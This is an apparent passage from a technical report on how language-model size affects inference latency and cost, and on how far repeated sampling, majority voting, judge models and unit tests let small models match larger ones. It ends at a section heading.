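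Message delays matter because they add up over hundreds of steps. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's work, notes that under one standard protocol, combining results across an eight-chip H100 server takes 30 microseconds, even for a single byte. Llama 3 70B needs 320 such steps per token, so these delays alone would take nearly 10 milliseconds per token, before counting the time to read any weights. Faster protocols shorten the delay but don't eliminate it.

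### How well the square-root rule fits

Google published the best early data. Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, timed three sizes of PaLM, a family of dense models, on Google's own chips. They tried many batch sizes and numbers of chips for each. Erdil read the lowest latencies off their chart:

| Model | Lowest measured latency per token | Square-root rule, starting from the 8B model |
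| --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM 8B | 4 ms | 4 ms |
| PaLM 62B | 13 ms | 11 ms |
| PaLM 540B | 32 ms | 33 ms |

The fit is very good, though it is based on three models. Pope's group had already described the relation as roughly a square root, so Erdil's derivation explains the pattern after the fact. The configurations Pope's group describes in detail are slightly faster than the chart readings, at about 11.4 milliseconds for the 62-billion-parameter model and 28.5 for the largest.

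Erdil also compared the rule with commercial services. The fastest provider using Nvidia chips in 2024 served Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second. From that speed, the rule predicts 135 tokens per second for a model with 70 billion parameters and 56 for one with 405 billion. Llama 3 70B ran at about 150, and Erdil reports that the speeds for 405 billion were also consistent with the rule.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Erdil's more detailed model includes data transfer time, and under that model no provider could have reached the observed speed for the 70-billion-parameter model by generating one token per pass. The provider had probably used speculative decoding, a shortcut described below. Erdil says that several effects missing from the simple derivation seem to cancel out, and Epoch AI recommends the rule only for rough comparisons.

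Here is what it implies for a smaller dense model with a similar serving setup:

| Size | Cost per token | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One half | One half | 1.4 times as fast |
| One tenth | One tenth | 3.2 times as fast |
| One hundredth | One hundredth | 10 times as fast |

If a large model writes 50 tokens per second, a 1,000-token answer takes 20 seconds. A model with a tenth of the parameters would write an answer of the same length in 6.3 seconds. Ten answers from the smaller model would cost about as much as one from the large model. The server would take 63 seconds to generate them one after another, but only 6.3 seconds to generate them in parallel.

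### What providers pay and charge

Pope's measurements support the claim that cost is proportional to size when responses don't need to be fast. The 540-billion-parameter model is 8.7 times as large as the 62-billion-parameter one, and with 512 requests in a batch it used 9.4 times as much chip time per token. In the fast configurations, with smaller batches, it used only about 5 times as much.

A provider can therefore sell extra speed without changing the model. When Pope's group cut the batch for the 540-billion model from 512 requests to 64 and stored its weights in half as many bits, the model ran 3.3 times as fast and used 2.4 times as much chip time per token. Willison (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic began selling a "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6 that was 2.5 times as fast at six times the price. Anthropic did not explain how it worked, but smaller batches are an obvious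 way. To get 2.5 times the speed from a smaller dense model, a customer would need one about a sixth of the size, and would pay less per token.

Prices follow size only loosely. In the 2024 data that Erdil used, Llama 3 70B cost 90 cents per million tokens and the 8B version cost 20 cents, so a model 8.75 times as large cost 4.5 times as much. In his detailed cost model, if customers value speed highly, the best 16-bit setup costs $6.54 per million tokens for Llama 3.1 405B and $0.52 for Llama 3 70B. The larger model is 5.8 times as large but costs 12.6 times as much, because its provider has to spend more on speed to keep it usable.

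### Mixture-of-experts models

All of the above is about dense models. A mixture-of-experts model does arithmetic only with its active parameters, but the amount it reads from memory depends on how many requests the server is handling at once. For a single request, the chips read only the experts that request uses. As the number of requests grows, the chips soon have to read nearly all the experts, because different requests use different ones.

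If 1 expert in s is active for each token and requests choose experts at random, the expected share that a batch of b requests reads is 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b. For a model that uses 1 expert in 32, this gives:

| Batch size | Share of experts read |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 32 | 64% |
| 100 | 96% |

On a busy server, a mixture-of-experts model does as little arithmetic as a small model but moves as much data from memory as a large one. It is still fast because splitting whole experts across chips requires much less communication than splitting matrices. Erdil's detailed model of inference speed gives a maximum of 215 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3, which has about 670 billion parameters in total, and 189 for the dense Llama 3 70B.

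Published speeds for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family do not follow total size. Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 9B (Reasoning)* (2026), which relays measurements by Artificial Analysis, gives 104.5 tokens per second for the dense 9-billion-parameter model. Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 122B A10B (Non-reasoning)* (2026) gives 145.1 for a mixture-of-experts model more than 13 times as large, with 10 billion active parameters. Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Reasoning)* (2026) gives the highest speed of the three, 180.7, for a model with only 3 billion active parameters. Active parameters alone don't explain the order either, since the 122B model is faster than the dense model despite having slightly more of them. A provider chooses how many chips and how large a batch to give each model, and those choices can outweigh a small difference in size.

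On the newest servers, fixed delays may take more time than reading weights. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled Kimi K2.6, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, on racks of 72 Nvidia chips. In theory, a rack can read all the weights in 0.87 milliseconds. Using 111 real runs of the preceding version, Kimi K2.5, to calibrate its calculations, Epoch estimated that memory delivers 30% of its rated speed and that each step has a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds. With a small batch, a step then takes 7.9 milliseconds, of which reading the weights takes 2.9. A model a tenth the size with the same fixed delay would run only 1.5 times as fast. It would probably have fewer layers and so a shorter delay, but on this estimate even the square-root rule could overstate how much speed a user gains from a smaller model.

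### Long contexts

As a model writes, the server stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Each request has its own cache, so requests in a batch can share each read of the weights but not reads of the cache.

For a long document, reading the cache can cost more than reading the model's weights. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, stores about 360 kilobytes of cache per token. With 100,000 tokens of context, the cache takes up 36 gigabytes per request, and the weights take up about 244 gigabytes. In any batch of more than seven such requests, the chips spend more time reading caches than weights. Erdil calculates that the cache reads alone cost at least $6 per million output tokens, while the arithmetic for the weights would cost about 14 cents on a fully used chip.

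The size of the cache depends more on the attention design than on the number of parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is over five times as large as Mistral Large 2 but compresses its cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, so it reads about a sixth as much cache data for a context of the same length. With long contexts, a large model can therefore be cheaper to run than a smaller one with an older design.

Epoch calculates that Kimi K2.6, running on all the Nvidia chips in the study, could produce 20 billion output tokens per second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 128,000 tokens of input, the same model could produce only 500 million, a fortieth as many. Part of that drop comes from processing the longer input.

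A long prompt also delays the start of the answer. Epoch AI measured the wait for the first token in several closed models with reasoning turned off. At a context of 100,000 tokens, another 10,000 tokens added 0.07 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.13 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. At a million tokens, they added 0.22 seconds for Terra and 0.13 for Sonnet. Sonnet's delay grew roughly in proportion to the prompt and Terra's grew faster, which suggests that the two companies handle attention differently. Neither company publishes the models' sizes, but a fixed difference in size could not explain why Terra's added delay was smaller than Sonnet's at 100,000 tokens and larger at a million.

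### Using a small model to speed up a large one

With speculative decoding, a large model can generate more than one token per full pass. A small "draft" model writes a few tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass. That pass takes little longer than producing one token, because reading the weights takes most of the time.

The check ensures that the final text has exactly the same probabilities as text that the large model writes alone. If the large model gives a drafted token probability p and the draft model gave it q, the server accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. At the first rejection, the server discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the draft model did.

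Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70% to 90% between Llama models of different sizes, so a much smaller model can supply most of the tokens in a large model's answer. At an 80% acceptance rate, a draft of five tokens yields an average of about 3.4 tokens per pass.

Speculative decoding narrows the speed gap between large and small models, because a large model gains more from a quick draft. With Llama 3 8B as the draft model, Erdil's recommended setup for Llama 3 70B speeds up from 69 to 95 tokens per second, and his setup for Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71. The 70B model goes from being twice as fast to 1.3 times as fast, with little change in the cost of either model. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best current methods produce three times as many output tokens for a given batch size. The gain is smaller when the chips are already busy with arithmetic, because checking a draft adds more.

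### Faster hardware

Minimum latency falls only with the cube root of memory speed, so faster memory gives a less than proportional speedup. Groq's chips read their memory at up to 80 trillion bytes per second, 24 times as fast as an H100. The cube root of 24 is 2.9, and Erdil found that Groq's service was generally two to three times as fast as the best Nvidia one. The square-root rule also held roughly on Groq's hardware. In July 2024, Groq served Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters at 1,050 and 330 tokens per second, a ratio of 3.2.

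Other designs have gone much further. Cerebras makes a single chip 57 times the area of an H100, with 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip itself. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, builds one particular model into its hardware. Willison has recorded the speeds that these companies and their customers announced:

| Date | Hardware | Model | Tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | Cerebras | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,800 |
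| August 2024 | Cerebras | Llama 3.1 70B | 450 |
| October 2024 | Cerebras | Llama 3.1 70B | about 2,000 |
| August 2025 | Cerebras | Qwen3-Coder, 480B total, 35B active | 2,000 |
| February 2026 | Cerebras | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, size not published | over 1,200 |
| February 2026 | Taalas | Llama 3.1 8B | 17,000 |

Within two months, Cerebras served the 70-billion-parameter model faster than it had served the 8-billion one. The Taalas figure is about 18 times the maximum that Erdil's simple formula gives for an 8-billion model on H100s, though Taalas also compressed the weights to a mixture of 3 and 6 bits each. A difference in hardware can outweigh a tenfold difference in size, so we can learn little about the effect of size by comparing speeds unless both models run on the same system.

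OpenAI describes GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark as a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, but it also runs on faster Cerebras chips, so it is unclear how much of its speed comes from its smaller size. When Willison asked both models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, the full-size model took much longer but drew a much better pelican.

Some models generate many tokens together instead of one at a time. Google's DiffusionGemma starts with a rough version of them and refines it over several passes. It has 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active. In June 2026, Willison got 2,409 tokens from it in 4.4 seconds.

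### Time to a finished answer

The time a user waits for a complete answer is roughly the time per token multiplied by the number of tokens. Under the square-root rule, a dense model with a tenth of the parameters is 3.2 times as fast as the large one, so it finishes later if it writes more than 3.2 times as many tokens. It loses its cost advantage only if it writes ten times as many.

Dong and colleagues found that, among small models, a smaller one can easily take longer than a larger one if it writes more. Their 8-billion-parameter model took 2.7 seconds to write 128 tokens, while their 2-billion-parameter model took 4.1 seconds to write 256. On their tests of image understanding, the larger model giving a short answer often matched or beat the smaller one reasoning at length.

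Reasoning accounts for most of the wait in many current models. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 9B* page lists a delay of 47 seconds before the first word of the answer when the model reasons in writing, and 2 seconds when it doesn't.

The most detailed comparison of tokens per answer comes from Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, which they have since updated with models from 2026. They gave 200 problems in mathematics, programming and science to 37 models and settings. The Qwen3.5 family showed the strongest effect of size. The prices and the costs per correct answer in this table follow from their results:

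| Model | Correct answers | Tokens per problem | Price per million output tokens | Cost of all 200 problems | Cost per correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.5% | 116,200 | $0.15 | $3.50 | 8.1 cents |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 46.0% | 43,400 | $1.00 | $8.70 | 9.5 cents |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 53.5% | 23,600 | $2.08 | $9.80 | 9.2 cents |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 67.5% | 26,200 | $2.35 | $12.30 | 9.1 cents |

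The smallest model is 16 times cheaper per token than the largest, but only 3.5 times cheaper per problem because it writes 4.4 times as many tokens. It also gets far fewer problems right, so it is only 11% cheaper per correct answer. It loses its time advantage too. At the speeds Dataconomy lists, the 9-billion-parameter model would need about 18 minutes per problem, compared with 4 minutes for the 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and less than 3 for the 122-billion-parameter one.

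Overall costs are nearly tied, but they differ widely by subject, depending on whether the problems are within the small model's ability. On science questions, the smallest model wrote three times as many tokens as the largest and got 50% right against 67.5%, but each correct answer still cost about a quarter as much. On mathematics, it averaged 200,000 tokens per problem and solved 9%, so each correct answer cost more than twice as much as the largest model's.

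Du's group kept only the problems from a larger pool on which models differed most in the number of tokens they used, which exaggerates the effect. Where the service allowed it, they also had models pick the most probable token each time, which can make a reasoning model repeat itself until it reaches its limit. The average of 200,000 tokens on mathematics looks like a result of such repetition.

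They conclude that larger models generally write shorter answers, but several of their results don't fit. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is cheaper than Opus 4.6 and presumably smaller, averaged 16,200 tokens, compared with 28,600 for Opus. Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5 wrote a third fewer tokens than its Pro version. DeepSeek's V4-Flash wrote 15% more than the much larger V4-Pro, which is too little to matter. V4-Flash also got slightly more problems right and cost $4.70 for the whole set, compared with $12.60 for V4-Pro. Willison describes a similar result for a later V4-Flash on the Artificial Analysis index, where it cost about 3 cents per task and models with similar or lower scores cost ten times as much.

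Weak models may write at length even without a separate reasoning stage. *ListQA* (2026) tested how well models produce lists of facts, and reports that weaker models tended to give longer, less precise lists. Hakim's large models wrote more than his small ones, but only on problems he had selected because large models did badly on them.

A model's training seems to affect how many tokens it uses more than its size does. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy was within two points of Opus 4.6's, but it used about a quarter of the tokens. Gemma 4 31B averaged 3,800 tokens per problem and got 41.5% right. Each correct answer cost about 0.4 cents, far less than with any Qwen3.5 model. Du and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a length penalty that was stricter on easy problems. On their mathematics problems, its answers shrank from 41,400 tokens to 23,700, and its accuracy rose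 slightly, from 14.5% to 15.5%.

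## What repeated sampling can and cannot add

A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so ten answers from a small model usually differ. Generating all ten takes about as much compute as generating one answer with a dense model ten times the size. The ten answers can replace that single answer only if they include a correct one often enough and the user can tell which one it is.

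### Break-even on a single problem

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a larger model solves the problem with probability P in one attempt, the small model matches it at

k = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

A small model that succeeds 20% of the time needs five attempts to match a large one that succeeds 60% of the time, since four attempts give a 59% chance of at least one correct answer and five give 67%. If the small model has a tenth of the parameters, five attempts use half the computation of one attempt by the large model. A user who can recognise a correct answer can also run the attempts one at a time and stop at the first success, which lowers the average to 3.4 attempts.

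| Small model's chance per attempt | Attempts to match 60% | Attempts to match 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 5 | 11 |
| 10% | 9 | 22 |
| 5% | 18 | 45 |
| 1% | 92 | 230 |

When a model's success rate per attempt is small, halving it roughly doubles the number of attempts needed. A model a tenth of the size can make ten attempts with the computation the larger model uses for one. To get at least one success in those ten attempts as often as the larger model succeeds in one, it needs a success rate per attempt of at least 8.8% if the larger model's rate is 60%, and about 21% if it is 90%.

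### Averages hide the hard problems

The formula applies to one problem, but benchmarks report an average over many. The same average of 20% can come from very different mixtures of easy and hard problems:

| Where the 20% comes from | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% on every problem | 20% | 67% | 89% | 100% |
| 35% on half, 5% on the other half | 20% | 56% | 69% | 99.7% |
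| A smooth spread with many very hard problems | 20% | 41% | 50% | 71% |
| 40% on half, 0% on the other half | 20% | 46% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the small model's coverage never passes 50%, so it can't match a large model that gets 60%, no matter how many attempts it makes. This may happen when questions are about facts a small model never stored.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that any spread in difficulty lowers coverage below what the formula gives for the average difficulty. Extra attempts add little on problems the model has probably already solved, and the gains on hard problems are too small to make up for this.

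A tester can't easily tell which row applies. A model that fails a problem 100 times in a row may have no chance of solving it, but it could also have been unlucky with a success rate of almost 3%.

### From exponential gains to a power law

On a single problem, each extra attempt multiplies the chance of total failure by 1 − p, so that chance falls exponentially. Over whole benchmarks, progress is much slower. Brown and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem and found that the negative logarithm of coverage fell as a power law in the number of attempts. (Once coverage is high, this quantity is nearly the same as the share of problems still unsolved.)

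*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) starts its explanation from the distribution of p over the problems in a benchmark. The Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, is a convenient way to model this. It has two parameters, α and β, and its average is α/(α + β). Near zero, its density is proportional to p^(α−1), so a small α means that many problems are almost impossible for the model.

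After k attempts, the model has solved nearly all the problems with p well above 1/k and hardly any with p well below it. If p follows a Beta distribution across problems, the share with p below 1/k is proportional to k^−α when k is large. The share still unsolved therefore falls as k^−α, even though the chance of failing all k attempts at any given problem falls exponentially.

The third row of the table uses α = 0.25 and β = 1. With these values, the model solves 16% of the problems more than half the time, but has less than a 1-in-100 chance on 32% of them and less than a 1-in-10,000 chance on 10%. Reaching 60% coverage takes 26 attempts, compared with five if all the problems were equally hard. Reaching 90% takes about 6,750 instead of 11. Halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, or 16 times as many here.

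Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that, for large k, coverage follows a power law with exponent b if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1) and, under mild assumptions, only if it is. They checked this with Brown's records of Pythia models attempting 128 competition mathematics problems. The chance that all k attempts failed fell exponentially with k on each problem, but averaged across problems it fell as a power law. Distributions similar to the Beta fitted the success rates well once the researchers allowed for some models rarely solving even the problems they did best on.

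This lets a developer predict the results of heavy sampling with less compute, by estimating the distribution of p from a modest number of attempts and calculating coverage from it instead of extending the coverage curve. On simulated data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of the error from fitting the curve directly.

Benchmarks need not have this distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest it may arise because designers choose problems with a range of difficulty, and because researchers pay more attention to results that show a neat power law. The exponent depends on the model and the benchmark, so a developer can't assume it will be the same for a different set of tasks.

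### Correlated results

Two attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together because they share its difficulty. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if all problems are equally hard, and 1 if the model always solves some problems and never solves the rest. If a tester makes n attempts at each problem, the results tell the tester as much about average accuracy as this number of attempts, each at a different problem:

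n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

However large n becomes, n_eff can't exceed 1/ρ, which Bay and Yearick call the correlation ceiling. They calculated ρ from Brown's records for two Llama 3 models on two mathematics benchmarks and got values from 0.41 to 0.61. Ten thousand attempts at a problem were therefore worth about two. (The Beta distribution in the example above has a ρ of 0.44, so its spread is realistic.)

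Suppose a tester runs a small model 256 times on each of 100 problems and finds an average success rate of 20%. Treating all 25,600 attempts as independent would give a standard error of 0.25 percentage points. If the correlation ρ between attempts on the same problem is 0.5, the standard error is actually 2.8 points. A tester comparing a small model with a large one would therefore gain more precision by adding problems than by adding attempts at each problem.

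The correlation ceiling limits only this kind of measurement, not coverage or voting on a given problem, because one model's repeated attempts at the same problem are almost independent. Bay and Yearick checked this with records of five separate sessions of 256 attempts per problem. After they allowed for differences in difficulty, the remaining correlation was about 0.0007.

### Majority vote

High coverage is of little use without a way to pick out the right attempt. Ten blind guesses at a four-option question include the right option 94% of the time, but the guesser still doesn't know which one it is.

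The simplest method is to return the most common answer. Suppose the right answer to a question comes up in 30% of attempts. If the other 70% are spread evenly over seven wrong answers, a large enough vote will almost always be right. But if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, a large vote will almost always return that answer, and adding more attempts makes this more likely.

Over a whole benchmark, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this the modal ceiling. They measured it on existing records from Llama models released in 2024:

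| Test | Model | Single attempt | Vote | Coverage | Attempts per problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Llama 3 8B | 77% | 87% | 100% | 10,000 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 70B | 93% | 97% | 100% | 10,000 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | Llama 3.2 1B | 27% | 45% | 88% | 256 |

On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy with voting levels off at 87%, below the 93% that the 70-billion-parameter model gets in a single attempt. More attempts would not close that gap, but the smaller model would overtake the larger one if a perfect checker chose among its answers.

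On MATH-500, the vote's accuracy was close to its maximum after about 64 attempts. The 256 answers to a typical problem had only about as much variety as 13 equally common answers. The right answer won an outright majority on only 20% of the problems, so on more than half of the problems the vote got right, wrong answers outnumbered right ones but were more scattered.

The title *When More Sampling Hurts* slightly overstates these results. Extra votes lower accuracy on problems where the most common answer is wrong, but average accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 27% to 45% and then stayed roughly level. The coverage figures may also overstate the models' ability, because some correct answers in a large pool could come from lucky guesses or faulty reasoning.

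Voting also requires answers that can match exactly. Ten drafts of a letter or ten models of a company's sales will all differ, so voting can't select one.

### Scoring models

A scoring model, or judge, rates each answer so that the system can return the highest-scoring one. Unlike voting, this can select a correct answer that is rare among the samples, but how well it works depends on the quality of the judge.

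Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, study repeated sampling with a model simple enough to solve mathematically, in which every answer is a number. A regression trained on noisy examples produces a bell curve of possible answers, and the system draws k of them. A judge scores each one by its squared distance from the judge's estimate of the right answer.

Suppose the right answer is 0 and the sampled answers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One attempt has an average squared error of 1. With unlimited attempts, the highest-scoring answer matches the judge's estimate. The squared error falls to 0.25 if that estimate is off by 0.5, but rises to 4 if it is off by 2.

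With a good enough judge, every extra attempt helps. If the judge is perfect, the squared error falls as 1/k², because the closest of k answers is typically about 1/k away from the truth. With a poor judge, the error grows once the number of attempts passes an optimal number. Choosing somewhat at random among the high-scoring answers also helps, because always taking the top one amplifies the judge's mistakes.

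Halder and Pehlevan saw similar patterns when Llama 3 8B answered GSM8K questions. With a general 7-billion-parameter model as judge and a simple prompt, results were best at a limited number of attempts. With a judge trained to check every step of mathematical reasoning, error kept falling almost steadily as attempts increased. They present these tests as qualitative support for the theory, not as a measurement of its constants.

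They also compare using extra compute for more attempts with using it for more training data. With a perfect judge and plenty of data already, more attempts help far more. This advantage shrinks as tasks get harder, which in their model means noisier data. This doesn't show that a larger model would be the better choice on hard tasks, because they didn't compare sampling with adding parameters.

The basic theory also assumes that a model's answers follow a bell curve, which always gives some chance of an answer close to the truth, so every problem can be solved with enough samples. This leaves out the most serious difficulty for small models, which is that they may have no chance of getting close on some problems. In a more general version of the theory, the error falls more slowly when the model rarely produces answers near the truth.

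### Tests that accept wrong answers

A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid, so it can turn coverage directly into accuracy. Most software has only unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A wrong program can pass these tests, and Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that such false positives cap accuracy even with an unlimited budget.

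Suppose a system keeps sampling programs until one passes. If a fraction p of the model's programs are correct, and the tests accept every correct program and a fraction f of the wrong ones, the program it returns is correct with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

This depends on p, not on the number of attempts. The same tests are therefore less reliable for a weaker model, because it produces more wrong programs for each correct one.

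Stroebl and colleagues estimated these quantities for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They counted 58% of the tasks as easy, with an 87% success rate per attempt, and 42% as hard, with a 13% success rate. The tests accepted about a quarter of the wrong programs. By the formula, a program that passes is correct 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% of the time on a hard one. Resampling can raise the model's overall accuracy from 56% to 72% at most, so the model cannot match a larger one that gets 80% in one attempt.

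A bug that passes the tests can also cost more than a correct program is worth. With the same estimates, the chances on each attempt, if all the earlier ones failed the tests, are:

| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Correct program passes | Wrong program passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

Each failure makes it more likely that the task is hard, and on hard tasks most of the programs that pass are wrong. If a hidden bug does as much harm as a correct program does good, the system should stop after two attempts. If the bug does ten times as much harm, the system shouldn't use this model at all.

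In the experiments behind the theory, Stroebl and colleagues used the original HumanEval tests to select programs, then checked those programs with a much larger set of hidden tests. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model, and did the same with 50 per task on a second benchmark. On both benchmarks, weaker models produced more false positives, meaning programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. Several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling.

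One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A false positive returned them rounded to integers, but passed the original tests because they contained only integers. False positives were also harder to read than correct programs, with worse naming and fewer comments.

When the penalty for a bug was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that part of the study. With smaller penalties the results varied more, and some models benefited from many more attempts. These models are now old, and today's would need harder tasks to show the effect. The formula still applies to any test that some wrong programs can pass.

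### Choosing how many attempts to make

If difficulty varies so much, giving every problem the same number of attempts is wasteful. After k attempts on a problem with success rate p, another attempt raises coverage by p(1 − p)^k. This gain is greatest when p is 1/(k + 1), not when the problem is hardest. An eighth attempt adds 4.9 percentage points on a problem with a success rate of 12.5%, but only 0.4 points at 50% and 0.9 points at 1%.

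A system with a reliable test can stop sampling when an answer passes, but without one it has to estimate the question's difficulty in advance. *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (Kashaniyan and Jannesari, 2026) tests hand-written rules that estimate how hard a question is and assign it between one and eight attempts. The rules can use the model's confidence in a short draft answer, but the main experiments ran without the draft, so the estimate came mostly from the question itself.

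The baseline made eight attempts at every question and used the same selection method. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B made 14.5% fewer attempts than the baseline, and its accuracy fell from 31.5% to 29.7%. On GSM8K it made 3.9% fewer, and its accuracy rose from 45.9% to 46.4%. Both accuracy changes are within the margin of error. Phi-3-mini, another small model, made 10.8% fewer attempts on competition mathematics and 1.4% fewer on GSM8K.

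These savings are small. Making seven attempts at every question would have saved 12.5% without any rules, and the main comparison doesn't show that this would have been less accurate. The rules also gave fewer attempts to the competition problems than to the easier school problems, perhaps because they treat long questions as harder and school word problems are long. The wording of a question seems to be a weak guide to how many attempts it needs.

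### Raising the ceilings

All of these limits depend on something that developers can improve. Better tests have the clearest effect. If the tests in the HumanEval example rejected more of the wrong programs, the ceiling would rise as follows:

| Wrong programs that the tests reject | Highest accuracy from resampling |
| --- | --- |
| 75% | 72% |
| 95% | 89% |
| 99% | 97% |

Stroebl and colleagues found that a subset of tasks with poor tests caused most of the problem, so a developer may only need to fix those tests. But someone with a new task rarely has human-written tests, and tests written by a language model can reject correct programs or be wrong in the same way as the program. Stroebl and colleagues did not settle how much such tests would change the results.

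Another option is to combine two methods of selection. Halder and Pehlevan describe a method by Di and colleagues (2025) that first keeps the answers that come up often and then has a judge choose among them. This makes the judge less likely to choose a strange answer by mistake, but it also risks discarding correct answers that are rare.

Varying the prompt also helps, because it avoids using every attempt on a wording that doesn't work. Suppose one wording of a problem gives the model a 40% chance of success per attempt and another gives it none, and the user doesn't know which is better. Ten attempts with one wording chosen at random have a 50% chance of at least one success, while five attempts with each wording have a 92% chance. Sampling is therefore more valuable when success rates vary between attempts at the same problem, even though variation between problems makes it less valuable.

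Bay and Yearick cite work by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which varied prompts improved selection by a judge. They also expect more varied answers to raise the limit on what voting can achieve. They have proposed an experiment to test this but have not run it.

Using several different models helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. In Kohli (2026), the errors of nine judge models had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for n_eff, the nine were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

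A developer who expects heavy sampling could choose a different model size before training, and could also train the model to keep its answers varied. Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that post-training tends to concentrate a model's answers on the most common one. Undoing some of this could increase coverage if it made correct but rare answers more likely. It would help voting only if it took more probability from the leading wrong answer than from the right one. If both became less common at the same rate, the same answer would still win.

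## Equal-budget tests of a larger model against more samples

Since 2024, several research groups have tested whether one answer from a large model is better than several from a small one on the same budget. They take existing models, limit the computation, time or money per problem, and let each model make as many attempts as fit within that limit. Which model does better depends on how hard the problems are, how the system picks an answer, and what the researchers count toward the limit.

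### Programs that come with tests

Small models do best when tests can pick out the right attempt. Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2024), in *The Larger the Better?*, compared four sizes of Code Llama, a family of programming models from Meta. They used HumanEval, a similar set of short Python tasks called MBPP, and APPS, which has 5,000 problems at three levels of difficulty. They measured the cost of an attempt in two ways, running each model on eight Nvidia A100 chips with the batch size that suited it best:

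| Model | Arithmetic, relative to 7B | Server time, relative to 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | 1 | 1 |
| 13B | 1.95 | 1.7 |
| 34B | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| 70B | 10.4 | 14.2 |

The 7B model therefore gets 10 attempts for each attempt by the 70B model if the budget is arithmetic, and 14 if it is time. (This is the server's time over a large batch of problems, so it measures cost and not how long one user waits.)

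On HumanEval and MBPP, the 7B and 13B models beat the two larger ones at every budget, by up to 15 percentage points. They reached 60% on HumanEval in a quarter of the time the larger models needed. On APPS, the 7B model kept up at small budgets, up to about eight of its own attempts when the budget was measured in arithmetic operations, and then fell slightly behind. The 13B model was the best or close to the best at almost every budget. On the hardest APPS problems, those at competition level, it led the 70B model by about 5 points when both had equal time and matched it when both used the same number of arithmetic operations. Hassid and colleagues suggest that a task of a given difficulty may require a minimum model size.

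These results probably overstate how well the small models did, because the same tests were used both to choose the program and to grade it, and weaker models write more incorrect programs that pass.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison between Llama 3 8B and 70B. They counted all the arithmetic, including attention, but counted reading the prompt only once per problem. For the same amount of arithmetic, the 8B model had higher coverage on GSM8K, on the MATH competition problems and on MiniF2F, where the model writes formal proofs that a program can check. The 70B model was almost always better on CodeContests, which consists of competitive programming problems.

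When they plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of attempts, models from the same family traced curves of about the same shape, shifted sideways. This may explain why the same model tends to do better at every budget. A sideways shift on a logarithmic scale means that the small model needs a fixed multiple of the larger one's attempts to reach any given coverage. Llama 3 8B uses 8.75 times less compute per attempt than the 70B model. If it needs five times as many attempts, it uses less compute in total at every level of coverage, and if it needs twenty times as many, it always uses more.

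The pattern is only approximate, and it can't hold for a model that has no chance of solving a problem. Eight Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters, solved nothing on CodeContests in 10,000 attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues think Pythia had seen too little code in training. Gemma 2B, which is smaller than the largest Pythia model, solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

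A user who doesn't already know the answers can benefit from only one of the 8B model's three wins, the one on formal proofs. On MATH, increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised the model's coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but raised its accuracy by less than a percentage point when voting or a scoring model chose the answer.

### Choosing without tests
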